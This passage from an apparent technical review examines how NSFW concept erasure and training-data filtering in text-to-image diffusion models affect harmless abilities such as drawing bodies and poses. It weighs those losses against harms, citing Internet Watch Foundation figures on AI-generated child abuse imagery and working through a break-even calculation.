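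*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 methods and measures how specifically each one removes exposed genitals. The score is the percentage reduction in exposed genitals minus the percentage reduction in other exposed body parts. A method that removes 90 percent of exposed genitals and 30 percent of other exposed parts scores 60 points, and one that removes 90 percent of both scores zero. A low score suggests that the method covers up or removes bodies in general. The score doesn't distinguish between a bare arm that is now covered by a sleeve and one that is no longer in the image.

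Telling a method to preserve "person" may protect some body parts better than others. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) finds that Stable Diffusion associates "person" more with feet than with female breasts. More encouragingly, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) shows pictures from a model that no longer draws nudity but still draws people doing yoga and taking showers. These pictures are selected examples, with no count of failures.

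All of these studies check whether people or bare skin appear, but none grades difficult poses as HAF-Bench does. Running that benchmark's 500 prompts before and after erasing nudity would be an easy way to test whether the erasure makes such poses worse. The test would need a newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which these studies usually use, because that model already draws bodies so badly that further damage would be hard to see.

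### CARE

In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) try to remove only what is specific to a concept. Their method, CARE (unrelated to ReCARE), works while the model is drawing and leaves the weights unchanged. It builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, which subtracts from each prompt word's value vector the part that points in the direction of the erased concept. AdaVD's weakness is that the vector for Snoopy, for example, also contains whatever cartoon characters have in common.

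CARE therefore records the vectors of a few concepts to keep, usually six, and calculates a new direction:

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^T B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

Here $t$ is the vector of the concept to erase, the rows of $B$ are the $M$ vectors to keep, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the balance between erasing and preserving. In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, one for a general cartoon look and one for being Snoopy. Snoopy is (1, 1) and every character to keep is (2, 0). At full strength, AdaVD would change a kept character from (2, 0) to (1, −1). With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the new direction is (0.22, 2), which is almost entirely in the number for being Snoopy, and CARE would change the same character only to (1.98, −0.22).

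Upman and colleagues used FID, where lower is better, to measure how well a model preserved the concepts they had not erased. When they erased Snoopy, CARE scored better than AdaVD on all five other subjects tested. For example, the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.43 with CARE, compared with 5.72 with AdaVD, and for dogs it was 1.95, compared with 2.32. When they erased Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. There were two small exceptions, both among the artists and celebrities.

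Erasure became weaker when Snoopy and Mickey were removed together. Mickey's CLIPScore, which should be low for an erased character, was 26.57 in the original model, 19.93 with AdaVD and 22.55 with CARE, so CARE achieved only about 60 percent of AdaVD's reduction. Erasure can also fail if $\gamma$ is set too low. At 0.1, the model still drew Bruce Lee almost as before.

The table of preservation results may contain an error. After CARE erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIPScore fell from 27.30 to 22.74, while AdaVD left it at 27.25. By that measure CARE did more collateral damage, even though its FID was better. But when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, SpongeBob's score fell only to 27.24, and erasing a second character should not reduce the damage.

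Upman and colleagues tested erasing characters, artists and celebrities, but not nudity. Like other safeguards that don't change the model's weights, CARE suits a hosted service better than an open release.

### Why erasure is a poor guide to filtering

Gandikota and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, version 2.0 produced 417, and version 1.4 with nudity erased by ESD produced 134. Erasure removed more nudity than Stability AI's filter did, with a tiny fraction of the computing. The researchers didn't compare how well the erased and filtered models drew clothed people. They mention that filtering may have hurt version 2.0, but they are repeating users' reports, so this is not separate evidence.

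Distorted bodies after erasure are weak evidence that filtering also distorts bodies, because the two methods affect a model differently. Filtering removes examples, so the model may never learn a pose, but its training doesn't penalise it for drawing one, and it has hundreds of thousands of further steps in which to learn about bodies from other pictures. ESD takes a model that can already draw the pose and trains it to avoid anything that looks like the erased concept, without using ordinary pictures that might repair the damage.

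Filtering and erasure also put different harmless concepts at risk. Filtering can affect things that appear in the same photographs as the removed material, as playgrounds do with children, while erasure can affect things the network represents in a similar way. A model trained without any photographs of goldfish could still learn to draw guppies from the photographs that remain, but after several kinds of erasure aimed at goldfish, a model often can't draw guppies. The two groups of concepts can overlap, because things that appear together in pictures can end up with similar representations. For example, Kim and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh also suppressed stars.

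Erasing a concept does not always have more local effects than filtering the training data. UCE changes only the layers that process the prompt, and it mostly damages the model's handling of related words. But the broad version of ESD made a model worse at drawing objects unrelated to nudity. Filtering out 1.2 percent of the training data had no measurable effect on average quality in an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, while removing 38 percent worsened results on unrelated prompts in an experiment by Rajan and colleagues.

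The erasure results are more relevant to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than to version 2.0, because the newer model's undisclosed safeguards may have included concept erasure. If they did, the failures that Kim and colleagues found would closely match the model's failures in drawing bodies on grass.

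## Predicting which abilities will suffer

Stability AI loosened the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 only after users had complained about the finished model. A developer that could predict which abilities a filter would harm could fix it before paying for a training run. The simplest clue is how many pictures of a subject remain after filtering. OpenAI roughly checked this by counting words in captions before and after filtering, but a count is only useful if the developer knows how many pictures a model needs to learn a subject.

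### How many pictures it takes to learn a face

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images a model needs to draw a particular person or an artist's style recognisably. They compared how well existing models draw people who have few pictures in the training data with how well they draw people who have many. Training many models on different numbers of pictures of the same person would be more direct, but they expected this to cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 pictures.

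One study covered 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 artists. The researchers searched the captions for each name and used a recognition program to check which images showed the person or the style. Only about 60 percent of the images did. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and measured how closely these resembled the real ones. Rare names produced almost no resemblance, and the researchers used a standard statistical method to find the number of images at which resemblance jumped.

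| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The paper's main table gives 399 ± 3 images, but that margin is for an average over 1,000 random subsets of the names. Elsewhere the paper gives 399 ± 85, which better reflects the uncertainty. The researchers also trained models on new concepts with varying numbers of pictures, and the thresholds they measured were within 10 percent of their earlier estimates.

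Filtering may partly explain the high figure for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Verma and colleagues counted images in all of LAION-5B, but Stability AI trained version 2 on a filtered subset. If the filtering removed 40 percent of the celebrity photographs, a count of 617 would correspond to about 370 training images, the same as for version 1.5. The new text encoder could also explain the difference.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, an earlier version of the study, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked into names that broke the pattern. One celebrity had 706 images, well above the threshold, but the model couldn't draw her. She was alone in only 6 of them, so the researchers suspect the model couldn't learn which face the name belonged to. An actor with only 172 images came out well because another 12,177 images used a different spelling of her name.

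Poses are likely to cause both problems. A photograph of someone lying on a beach may have the caption "Summer in Nice", so a caption search would miss it and the model would learn little from it about the word "lying". The threshold could also be quite different for a pose than for a face. People lying down vary much more from picture to picture than one person's face does, which should make the pose harder to learn. But the pose might also be easier in one respect, because a model can learn about bodies from pictures of everyone, but about a particular face only from pictures of that person.

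### Performance and frequency

If a threshold were the whole story, a filter could remove pictures down to a few hundred at no cost. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a more gradual relationship. They took 4,029 concepts and counted the training images in which both the caption and an image-tagging program found the concept. Across 34 models, performance tended to rise by a similar amount each time the count grew tenfold:

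$$S(n) \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $S$ is the model's score on a concept with $n$ training images, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that model. If a filter keeps a share $r$ of the images, the score changes by $b \log_{10} r$. Halving the images lowers the score by about $0.3b$ points, whether the count falls from 1,000 to 500 or from a million to half a million.

The clearest numbers come from CLIP models, which recognise images instead of drawing them. One model trained on 400 million LAION images scored 46 percent on concepts with 1 to 10 matching training images and 65 percent on those with 1,000 to 10,000, a gain of about 6 points for each tenfold increase in images. Across the ten CLIP models, the gain ranged from about 6 to 10 points. The LAION model scored 47 percent on concepts with no matching images. The count may have missed some images, but the model had probably also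 learned a lot from images of other things.

The evidence for image generators is weaker. Udandarao and colleagues examined 24 of them and found that aesthetic scores rose with a concept's frequency in the training data, but existing human ratings were inconsistent. They therefore had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw headshots of 360 people, and six participants compared the results with real photographs. The likeness improved steadily with the logarithm of each person's frequency.

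Verma and colleagues found that a model's ability to draw a person's face improves suddenly at a certain number of training images, while Udandarao and colleagues found gradual improvement. Both results can be right, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged over groups of people. If each person's likeness appears suddenly at a different number of images, the average will rise gradually.

Using the slope to predict a filter's effect is riskier, because the trend compares different subjects within one model, and common subjects may also be easier to draw. When Friedrich and colleagues cut their training set from 8 million images to 100,000, every subject lost almost 99 percent of its pictures. At 6 to 10 points per tenfold change, accuracy should have fallen by 11 to 19 points, but CLIPScore hardly changed. Perhaps the generators needed fewer pictures than the trend suggests, or perhaps CLIPScore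 was not sensitive enough to detect the loss.

### Combining parts learned separately

Counts can also mislead because a model can combine things it has seen to draw something it hasn't. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using small diffusion models and pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The researchers trained the models on only some of the combinations, with an exact code in place of a caption, and then asked for the others.

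The models learned to draw combinations that were missing from the training data, but these took longer. In one run, combinations that differed from a training example in one property appeared after about 20 passes through the data. A small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties, appeared after about 40 passes. A model whose training ends early may therefore draw familiar things well but fail at unusual combinations.

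The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If each is 90 percent, the score is 73 percent. If colour alone drops to 50 percent, the score falls to 41 percent. They explain the sudden appearance of new combinations with a simple formula for a task that needs $n$ separate skills:

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

Here $p$ is the chance of learning any one skill in a given step, and $t$ is the number of steps. If $p$ is 5 percent, the chance of having learned a given skill is 64 percent after 20 steps and 87 percent after 40. For a task that needs five skills, the chance of having learned all of them rises from 11 percent after 20 steps to 50 percent after 40.

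The multiplication is partly a scoring choice, since a score that gave partial credit would have risen more smoothly. But multiplying suits anatomy, because one impossible leg ruins a picture even if the rest of the body is drawn well.

Models could also fail to separate things that always appeared together in their training data. In one experiment by Okawa and colleagues, every small shape was a triangle, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on small circles made it forget other combinations. The researchers found some of the same patterns with photographs of faces, but they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

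A safety filter may not need to be perfect, because a model may learn nothing from a handful of harmful pictures. But for a subject as common as nudity, the filter would still have to be nearly perfect. LAION's classifier flagged about 175 million images in LAION-5B. If most of them are explicit, a filter would have to miss fewer than one in 200,000 to leave no more than 700.

### Nudes and anatomy

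The results with shapes support the view that a model can learn anatomy from pictures of swimmers and gymnasts, without nudes. The model would fail to learn it this way only if some necessary part appeared only in nudes. Such a part is hard to name for drawing clothed people, since a gymnast in a leotard shows fairly well how a thigh joins a hip.

The better argument against strict filtering is that it may also remove pictures of swimmers and gymnasts. The model would then get worse at several parts of an image at once, and the losses multiply. Or the remaining pictures may still show each part, but not in the combinations the model needs. If they show bare legs only on people standing up, and people lying down only under blankets, the model may draw a sunbather as badly as Okawa and colleagues' model drew small circles.

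But pictures of clothed sunbathers and gymnasts could fix either problem. Composition therefore supports the claim that a broad filter can make a model worse at drawing anatomy more than it supports the claim that a model needs to train on nudes.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Counting images doesn't help to predict the effects of concept erasure, which leaves the training data alone. What matters there is how close other concepts are to the erased one. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped this for 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion one at a time, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25, and counted how many an image classifier recognised among its top five guesses. The effect of erasing concept $e$ on concept $j$ is

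$$\Delta(e,j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

where $G_0$ is the recognition rate before the erasure and $G_e$ the rate afterwards. The full set of results forms a graph, with concepts as points and the damage as the strength of the links between them.

Most of the strong links were between concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, damaged other dogs and left vehicles almost unaffected. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Training the model to draw a Clumber spaniel in place of the springer did less damage to other concepts than training it to respond as if the prompt were blank.

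The oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells, were exceptions to this pattern. The model got worse at drawing them whichever concept the researchers erased, even "nudity" or "Van Gogh". Before any erasure, it had drawn each recognisably only about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for most of the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two vulnerable concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

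These objects may not be special. Suppose success depends on how strongly the model has learned a subject, following the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians often use for probabilities. An edit that lowers success on a well-learned subject from 99 to 97 percent would lower success on a weaker one from 60 to 33 percent. Developers therefore have reason to worry about anything the model already draws unreliably, which for many models includes people in unusual poses.

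Erasing "nudity" had little effect on the 25 concepts, but this is not very reassuring because none of them is a person. When Kim and colleagues erased nudity with AGE, which Bui and colleagues developed from these results, the edited model often failed to draw "a person". Damage also spreads further with some erasure methods, such as the broad version of Erased Stable Diffusion.

### A measure of entanglement

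Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, turned closeness into a number that a developer can calculate before editing a model. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 many prompts for each concept and recorded the average output of one cross-attention layer halfway through drawing. Each prompt gives one point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for a concept mark out a region. The entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

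$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

Here $R_u$ is the region of the concept to erase and $R_c$ is the region of another concept, each widened slightly. In practice, the researchers count how many of the target's points lie close to a point from a related concept. They treat two points as close if the distance between them is no more than the median distance between the target's own points.

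They argue that this overlap limits how cleanly any method can erase a concept. Suppose that after an edit no prompt produces a horse with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and that moving the layer's output by one unit can change this probability by at most $L$. A prompt that always produced a horse must then have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Donkeys and other concepts share a portion $\kappa$ of the horse region, so their outputs must move as well. The average movement $\gamma$ for other concepts therefore satisfies

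$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If the concepts overlap at all, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon = 0$) and perfect preservation ($\gamma = 0$) can't occur together.

The proof is weakest in the step from horses to donkeys. It assumes that an edit which moves the horse points also moves the donkey points next to them, but an edit could treat them differently because the prompts contain different words. $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts, many of which may be far from horses, so the proof needs an extra assumption to connect $\kappa$ to $\gamma$. Even if the limit holds, it concerns movement inside the network, which does not necessarily make a picture of a donkey visibly worse.

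The table gives more persuasive evidence from Wang and colleagues, who used STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, to erase five concepts. The preservation score measures how well the edited model draws related concepts, with the original model scored as 100.

| Erased concept | Entanglement ($\kappa$) | Preservation score | Average movement of related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 75.9 |
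| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 257.0 |

In every row, the movement is between 281 and 304 times the entanglement, close to the straight line the formula suggests. But four of the five concepts are animals with similar values, so the evidence for a straight line depends heavily on the castle. Entanglement also can't explain all the damage, because erasing even the castle reduced the model's score on related buildings by two-thirds.

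The pattern was weaker in a broader test. The researchers added five concepts with entanglement between 0.37 and 0.83 and erased them with four methods. The average preservation score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as entanglement rose. The choice of method mattered much more. Average preservation across the original five concepts ranged from 18.0 with STEREO to 88.6 with Unified Concept Editing, which erased less reliably. None of the 13 methods tested scored both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preservation.

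The value of $\kappa$ also depends on how the researcher measures it. For the castle, it was 0.27 halfway through drawing but 0.77 at an earlier step, so comparisons mean little unless the settings are the same. The measure didn't work on FLUX, although erasure there also damaged related concepts far more than unrelated ones.

Wang and colleagues tested only objects and animals, not nudity. A researcher could estimate $\kappa$ for "nudity" from the unedited model alone, using swimmers, yoga and massage as the related concepts. A high value would be a warning against aggressive erasure.

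The difference between two networks' internal numbers is a poor measure of the damage from data filtering, because networks trained from scratch can arrange those numbers quite differently and still draw equally well. Similarity between the removed pictures and the remaining ones could also both add to the damage and limit it. If nudes and sunbathers share many features, removing the nudes takes away pictures that helped the model learn to draw sunbathers, but the model can still learn most of those features from the remaining pictures of sunbathers.

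### An invented example

Suppose a dataset contains 40,000 images of people lying down and a filter keeps 30 percent of them, or 12,000. The table divides these images into four invented groups. The last column applies the frequency trend of 6 to 10 points for each tenfold change.

| People lying down | Before | After | Compared with a threshold of 200–700 | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
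| In bed, mostly covered | 16,000 | 8,800 | Far above | 2–3 points |
| Clothed, on grass or a floor | 10,000 | 2,800 | Above | 3–6 points |
| In swimwear | 9,000 | 360 | Borderline | 8–14 points |
| Explicit | 5,000 | 40 | Below | 13–21 points |
| All | 40,000 | 12,000 | Far above | 3–5 points |

The filter appears harmless by the threshold and mildly harmful by the trend when only the total number of pictures is considered. The loss of 96 percent of the swimwear pictures is more worrying because, unlike the loss of explicit images, it was unintended. Developers should therefore count pictures for each combination of pose and clothing as well as for the pose as a whole.

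Drawing a picture combines several abilities, which could make the loss from filtering larger or smaller. Suppose a good picture of a sunbather requires the model to get the pose, the partly hidden limbs and the bare skin right, with success rates of 95, 90 and 95 percent. Multiplied together, these give an overall success rate of 81 percent. If the filter lowers the three rates to 90, 85 and 85 percent, the overall rate falls to 65 percent, a loss of 16 points, although no single rate fell by more than 10. But if the model can learn bare limbs from people standing on beaches and poses from clothed people on grass, the three rates might barely change.

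Predicting damage from an ability's closeness to the unwanted concept gives a different forecast, and this method applies only to erasure. If the developer skipped the filter and erased "nudity" from the finished model, all 40,000 images would have contributed to its training, but the model could still get worse at drawing sunbathers because they resemble the erased concept. The risk would be greater if the model was already bad at drawing people lying down.

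None of these studies trained matched models with and without a safety filter, so the example's forecasts about filtering are all extrapolations. The closest real case is the "playground" result. It fits the idea that a model fails when too few pictures of something survive filtering, but Creţu and colleagues didn't report how many playground pictures their filters removed. Someone with the filtered datasets could count them now, without training anything. If there is a threshold, the datasets behind the failed models should contain only a few hundred playground pictures. If the frequency trend is the better guide, the ratings should track the logarithm of the share of playground pictures each filter kept.

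## Weighing the losses against the harms

A developer who expects a filter to make a model worse at drawing sunbathers still has to weigh that loss against the harms the filter would prevent when deciding whether to use it.

### The harms

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to view child sexual abuse material. In 2025, it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026), 14 percent more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos, compared with 13 the year before, and put 65 percent of them in the most extreme category. Girls made up 97 percent of the children in the illegal AI images.

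If the IWF counted both years in the same way, videos account for the whole increase, and still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. That fall doesn't mean that image generators became safer, because offenders may have moved to video and the figures cover only what the analysts found.

Children also report fakes of themselves. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from Report Remove, a British service for under-18s. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of sexual images that the children believed someone had faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI, and the figures exclude adults.

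The images can damage a victim's reputation and mental health. Offenders also rework old abuse images, which harms the survivors again. CISPA points out that even a picture of a child who doesn't exist can do harm, because investigators may waste time trying to find the child.

These figures show that the problem is serious, but not how much of it a training-data filter would prevent. Much of the material comes from models customised after release. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on one dark web forum, some made to depict identified victims.

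### What the law settles

Removing photographs of real child abuse from training data involves no trade-off, because it is illegal for developers to hold them and a model loses no legitimate ability without them. LAION found that classifiers alone are not reliable enough to catch this material and recommends matching images against lists from organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

LAION also dropped about 65 million image–text pairs with very high NSFW scores and suspicious captions, to catch images missing from those lists. That was roughly 29,000 pairs for every listed link it found. Most were presumably lawful but, given their scores, probably pornographic, so few harmless abilities are likely to have depended on them.

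The law on AI-generated sexual images of children varies by country. Britain bans such images however they were made. In the United States, prosecutors can charge people who produce them, but a district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. In March 2026, Britain was close to outlawing tools made to generate these images, and the European Union was negotiating similar rules. As the IWF describes them, these measures target tools for abuse and don't specify which lawful pictures the developer of a general image model should leave out.

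The trade-off begins with lawful pornography and ordinary photographs of children, because a model may combine what it learns from each. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), an annual report for the American child-safety organisation Thorn, sets out a principle, accepted by many AI companies, that developers should address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data for images, video and audio. In a checklist, Thorn (2025) simply tells developers to separate the two.

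A developer can follow this advice by removing either pictures of children or sexual pictures from the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested removing pictures of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Most developers that describe their filters remove sexual images instead, as Mostaque did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. This has the advantage of helping to protect adults as well as children, since a model that draws nudity badly is less useful for faking nudes of either, while removing pictures of children does nothing to protect adults.

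Neither choice is easy to test directly. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that American law forbids companies from testing their models with child abuse material, even if it is simulated. Meta told Thorn much the same. Published tests therefore tend to measure something lawful, such as how often a model draws nude adults.

### How much filtering achieved in Stable Diffusion 2

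*Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced I2P (inappropriate image prompts), the best-known test of how often image models produce inappropriate pictures. The researchers searched an online gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures for terms in seven categories, including sexual content, violence and hate, and collected the 4,703 prompts behind the closest matches. They had each model draw ten pictures per prompt. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it, one trained on a wide range of disturbing images and the other used to detect exposed genitals.

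The paper also proposes a way to steer a picture away from unsafe content while the model is drawing it. To the two noise estimates in classifier-free guidance, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, made with a list of unwanted things such as "nudity" and "blood" as the prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + s\,\left[\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} - \mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})\right]$$

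The factor $\mu$ varies across the numbers in the latent, and is zero wherever the prompt doesn't seem to pull the picture towards the unwanted things. All but the strongest of the four recommended settings also leave the first few steps unsteered, so the picture keeps its general composition. The table shows the share of inappropriate pictures, with steering at the second-strongest setting.

| I2P prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | 1.4 with steering | 2.0 with steering |
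|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 29% | 9% | 8% |
| Violence | 43% | 44% | 17% | 19% |
| Hate | 40% | 44% | 15% | 20% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 40% | 13% | 13% |

Filtering reduced harm surprisingly little here. For sexual prompts, the filtered version 2.0 drew inappropriate pictures only 6 percentage points less often than the unfiltered 1.4, while steering 1.4 lowered the rate by 26 points. The filter made no difference overall, but it was aimed at sexual images, so there was no reason to expect it to reduce violence or hate.

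Even the 6 points may not all be due to the filter. The researchers picked the prompts because they had led an early version of Stable Diffusion to draw inappropriate pictures. A model with a different text encoder might draw such pictures less often, regardless of its training data. The classifiers also flag some harmless pictures, which makes the remaining rates look higher than they are.

The filter did better when the prompt didn't ask for nudity. The researchers prompted the models with the names of 50 countries, each followed by "body". Version 1.4 drew explicit nudity in 36 percent of the pictures, and the filtered version 2.0 did so in 12 percent. Steering lowered those rates to 9 and 6 percent.

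The training data explains why such a vague prompt produced so many nudes. Of the 100 pictures in LAION's English-language data that CLIP rated closest to "japanese body", 90 were explicit. Version 1.4 produced explicit images more often for Japan than for any other country. A user who entered that prompt to get an anatomy chart or a picture about body image was likely to get pornography, so an unfiltered model can fail lawful users too.

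Steering also worsened FID on ordinary captions, from 14.43 to 18.28 at the setting in the table. People nevertheless judged the steered picture at least as good as the original in 63 percent of comparisons. Those comparisons used general prompts, so they are weak evidence about pictures of swimmers or wrestlers. The researchers noticed that their medium setting tended to put nude figures in bikinis, while stronger settings added something more like a dress.

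Steering also depends on the model having learned what unsafe content looks like, so the researchers advise against removing all such images from the training data. In their tests, steering worked about as well on the filtered model, version 2.0, as on the unfiltered one. But version 2.0 could still draw a good deal of nudity, so the result doesn't show how well steering would work on a model that had learned nothing about it.

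### A break-even calculation

To weigh the two sides, a developer needs to know what a filter adds on each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stricter filter prevents 2 more unsafe images in every 10,000 requests and spoils 150 more lawful ones. If an unsafe image does harm $h$ and a spoiled image does harm $c$, the stricter filter is worth using only if

$$2h \geq 150c, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{c} \geq 75$$

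For the filter to be worthwhile, one unsafe image must be at least 75 times as bad as one spoiled image. Most people would consider a realistic fake nude of a real child far more than 75 times as bad as a sunbather with a twisted arm, but many would see no harm in a nude of a fictional adult that an adult asked for. The result therefore depends on which unsafe images the filter prevents. If only one in twenty is seriously harmful and the rest harm nobody, each seriously harmful image must be 1,500 times as bad as a spoiled one for the filter to break even.

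Other assumptions matter as well:

| Invented case, per 10,000 requests | Unsafe images prevented | Lawful images spoiled | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 150 | 75 |
| Half of the people who are stopped succeed with another model | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Two-thirds of spoiled pictures come out well on a second try | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| A better classifier halves the damage to lawful pictures | 2 | 75 | 37.5 |

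The calculation adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. An illustrator who gets a spoiled picture loses some time but can try again or use another program. The person in a fake nude may never have used an image generator, gains nothing from its ability to draw better anatomy, and can't take the picture back once it has spread. This is a reason to give unsafe images more weight than a simple count would.

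The losses aren't spread evenly among lawful users. A strict filter may remove far more pictures of women than of men, as LAION's classifier did in the audit by Leu and colleagues. People who draw athletes, dancers or swimmers could also lose much more than people who draw harbours.

Rates per request are also a poor measure of the risk from a determined user, who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. Halving $r$ from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance from 149 to 299. Those extra attempts matter a lot on a service that bans people for trying, but on a private computer they may only mean a longer wait.

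The benefit is also much harder to measure than the loss, so a developer could easily have good evidence of the loss but almost no evidence of the benefit. By the same standard as in earlier examples, detecting a fall from 10 to 8 unsafe images per 10,000 would take about 350,000 pictures from each version of the model. Detecting 150 more spoiled pictures per 10,000 would take about 11,500 if the original success rate was 80 percent.

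Nichol and colleagues showed that a company can release a model that can't draw people. Companies that sell general image generators don't do this, so they already accept some risk in exchange for usefulness. Some people reject this kind of tradeoff because they think no number of spoiled pictures could justify one abuse image. Taken literally, that view would rule out any model that can draw people.

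### Alternatives to a strict filter

A looser threshold is the simplest way to recover lost pictures. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold also implies a judgement about harm. Let $R$ be how many times worse it is to keep one explicit training image than to lose one harmless image. A developer should then remove every image that scores above

$$p = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

Stability AI's cut-off of 0.1 for version 2.0 implies that keeping an explicit image is 9 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Its cut-off of 0.98 for version 2.1 implies that losing a harmless image is 49 times as bad as keeping an explicit one. The company is unlikely to have changed its mind so completely in two weeks. A cut-off of 0.2 would have been a smaller step, and if the scores were accurate, at least 80 percent of the images it put back into the training data would have been harmless.

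But the formula treats every image of the same kind as equally important. The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues suggests that the first unsafe images in a dataset do more harm than later ones, so even loosening the filter modestly could lose much of the protection. Losing a harmless image also matters more if few similar ones remain.

A better classifier misses fewer harmful pictures and wrongly removes fewer harmless ones, but good classifiers are expensive and hard for outsiders to evaluate. The best method for detecting children that Creţu and colleagues tested missed about 6 percent of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, told Thorn that its detectors for sexual content are about 95 percent accurate and that its tools for estimating age are less accurate. If explicit pictures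 are rare, a detector that is 95 percent accurate can remove more harmless web pictures than explicit ones.

There is even less information about classifiers for child abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market that can find new material, and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests. However, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for the company's classifier.

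Human reviewers could keep harmless pictures that a classifier flags. Metaphysic has people check every item, but it works with footage supplied by studios, not billions of web images. Reviewing flagged images also exposes staff to disturbing material. The French company Mistral AI told Thorn that it removes all nudity without looking at the content more closely, partly to spare its team. A broad filter can therefore protect workers, even if it also discards classical paintings.

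Rules can also differ by category, as OpenAI's did for DALL·E 3. A developer might remove anything that combines children with sexual content even at a very low classifier score, remove hard pornography at a moderate score, and keep swimwear and art unless the score is very high. Thorn's advice leaves room for a medical illustration model, for example, to learn from adult nudes if its training data contained no children. But each extra category needs its own reliable classifier.

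Adding pictures of clothed people in varied poses would make up for what the filter wrongly removed without changing the filter. A developer can commission them if the web doesn't have enough. Black Forest Labs already uses purpose-made images from vendors for its latest model, FLUX 3. Adding clothed pictures looks like the best remedy for lost poses because it puts no explicit pictures back, but nobody has published a matched test of it. It may also carry some risk, since a filtered model that Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned on attractive, safe pictures drew more unsafe ones.

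Checks on prompts and finished pictures don't affect what the model learns. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, 0.52 percent of the sexual prompts led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, the figure was 2.07 percent. These percentages fit one failure and four failures in 193 prompts, so the true rate for the newer system could be anything up to about 3 percent. OpenAI itself notes that the difference between the versions is not statistically significant. (It has since released ChatGPT Images 2.6.)

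Such checks make mistakes too, as Stable Diffusion's did with dolphins. OpenAI's evaluation used only prompts designed to cause trouble and doesn't report how many harmless requests the checks refuse. A mistaken refusal is at least visible and quick to correct, whereas a model that can't draw a pose may need further training.

### Why public weights change the choice

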